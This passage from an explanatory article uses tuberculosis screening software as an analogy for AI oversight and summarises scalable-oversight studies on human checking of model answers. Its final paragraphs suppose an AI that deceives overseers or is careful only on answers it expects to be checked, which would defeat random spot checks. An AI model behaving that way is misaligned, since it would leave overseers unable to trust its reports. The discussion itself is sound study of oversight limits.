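Stopping screening also means missing patients. At 100 people a day, the invented programme screens about one patient with tuberculosis each day, and the software finds 85% of them. If a fault cut this to 50%, the programme would miss about one more patient every three days. Sending everyone home for a day would mean missing nearly one patient, so it is worthwhile only if it ends a fault that would otherwise have lasted about three days or more. It is usually better to keep taking X-rays and suspend only the scoring.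 Staff can test people with symptoms, store the images and score them once a technician has fixed the problem or restored the previous version.

The power to stop the software doesn't help if nobody notices a fault, or if nobody acts on it. A manager whose funding depends on the number of people screened has a reason to delay, so the limits that trigger a stop should be in writing. If those limits are too strict, staff who have to stop the software every week for nothing will start to ignore the warnings.

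### What research on overseeing AI has found

The same question comes up with AI systems that write software, give advice or carry out long tasks. Researchers in a field called scalable oversight look for procedures that let a weaker but trusted judge, such as a person, check a stronger system's work. In one procedure, called debate, two copies of an AI system argue for opposite answers and the judge picks a winner.

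In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two simple procedures. In one experiment, 192 people recruited online answered difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question an OpenAI chatbot, which they knew was usually but not always right. People were right on about 55% of the questions before talking to it and 71% afterwards, still below the model's own 75%.

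Half of these people first read the model's arguments for both answers. This helped them when the model was wrong but did not significantly change their overall accuracy.

In another experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 such questions. They read the model's answer and then spent about 20 minutes on each question looking for evidence online. Half of them also received the model's suggestions about what to check. Those with the suggestions got 73% right and those without got 74%, while the model's answers were again 75% correct. After up to 16 hours of research per person, neither group did better on average than if they had accepted every answer, though some individuals did. The research also made people more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes, would produce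 this effect.

In an earlier, more encouraging study by Bowman and colleagues, people and a model together did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that this was probably because people often knew the answers to some questions that the model got wrong. They could do well by answering those themselves and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That advantage shrinks as models get more of those questions right. Similarly, a nurse who improves on tuberculosis software by asking about symptoms could add less if the software starts to take symptoms into account.

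Both experiments used models from 2023. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, which probably makes the remaining mistakes harder to spot.

Xu and colleagues also had their model split each question into smaller parts, answer them and pass the parts it was least sure of to people. On questions where the model had low confidence, this raised people's accuracy by 10 to 25 percentage points in three sets of questions about facts, long documents and difficult academic subjects. It made no difference in three sets about detecting deception. They suspect that the model had split up the topic of a conversation rather than the question of whether someone in it was being deceptive.

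Other work measures how much human review a system needs. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone's kidneys had been injured after a scan. GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach 76% with human help, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of its answers and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, probably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. But the method requires specifying how good the reviewer is. If an organisation assumes that its reviewers are always right, it will underestimate how much review it needs, or fail to notice that review makes the results worse.

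### What carries over from tuberculosis

The clearest lesson for other kinds of AI is to measure overseers on the cases where they disagree with the system, by finding out who was right in each. In Recchia and colleagues' experiments, someone who accepted every answer without checking would have scored 75%, so high overall accuracy or frequent agreement with the system is weak evidence that the person adds anything.

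Checking outcomes rather than opinions also helps. The freelancers' confidence was a poor guide to whether the model was right, just as a radiologist's signature in Manila was a poor guide to whether they agreed with the software. When someone can observe the result of an AI system's work, such as whether a forecast came true or a program ran correctly, the overseer can check a sample of results. The sample has to include work that nobody doubted, for the same reason that a clinic has to test some people the software cleared.

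But tuberculosis is an unusually easy case, because a laboratory can test sputum for it, and an X-ray that fools both the software and the radiologist doesn't affect the result. Even this test is imperfect, and a few of the people Ruperez and colleagues followed after negative results later developed tuberculosis. For a legal argument or a research plan, there may be no such test, or the result may take years. The overseer then has to rely on the judgement of a person or another AI system, and either may be fooled by the same mistakes.

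The software's task is also very narrow. It answers one question about one kind of image thousands of times, so a screening programme can count its flags, learn how many are normal and notice when the number changes. A general AI system may do a different job every hour, and its record on one kind of job may be a poor guide to how it does on the next, as Xu and colleagues found when a method that helped with facts did nothing for deception.

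Finally, tuberculosis software has no aims of its own. It can't try to hide a mistake, and it doesn't score an X-ray differently when someone is going to check the result. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, many of the people who corrected the chatbot caught it in contradictions or pieced together its answers to different questions. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was good at deceiving people. Random checks have a similar weakness. In the invented programme, tests on 425 unflagged people provide some evidence about the other 8,075 because the software treats them all alike. If an AI system could tell which of its answers someone was going to check, and had a reason to be careful only with those, finding no mistakes in the checked answers would be weak evidence about the rest.
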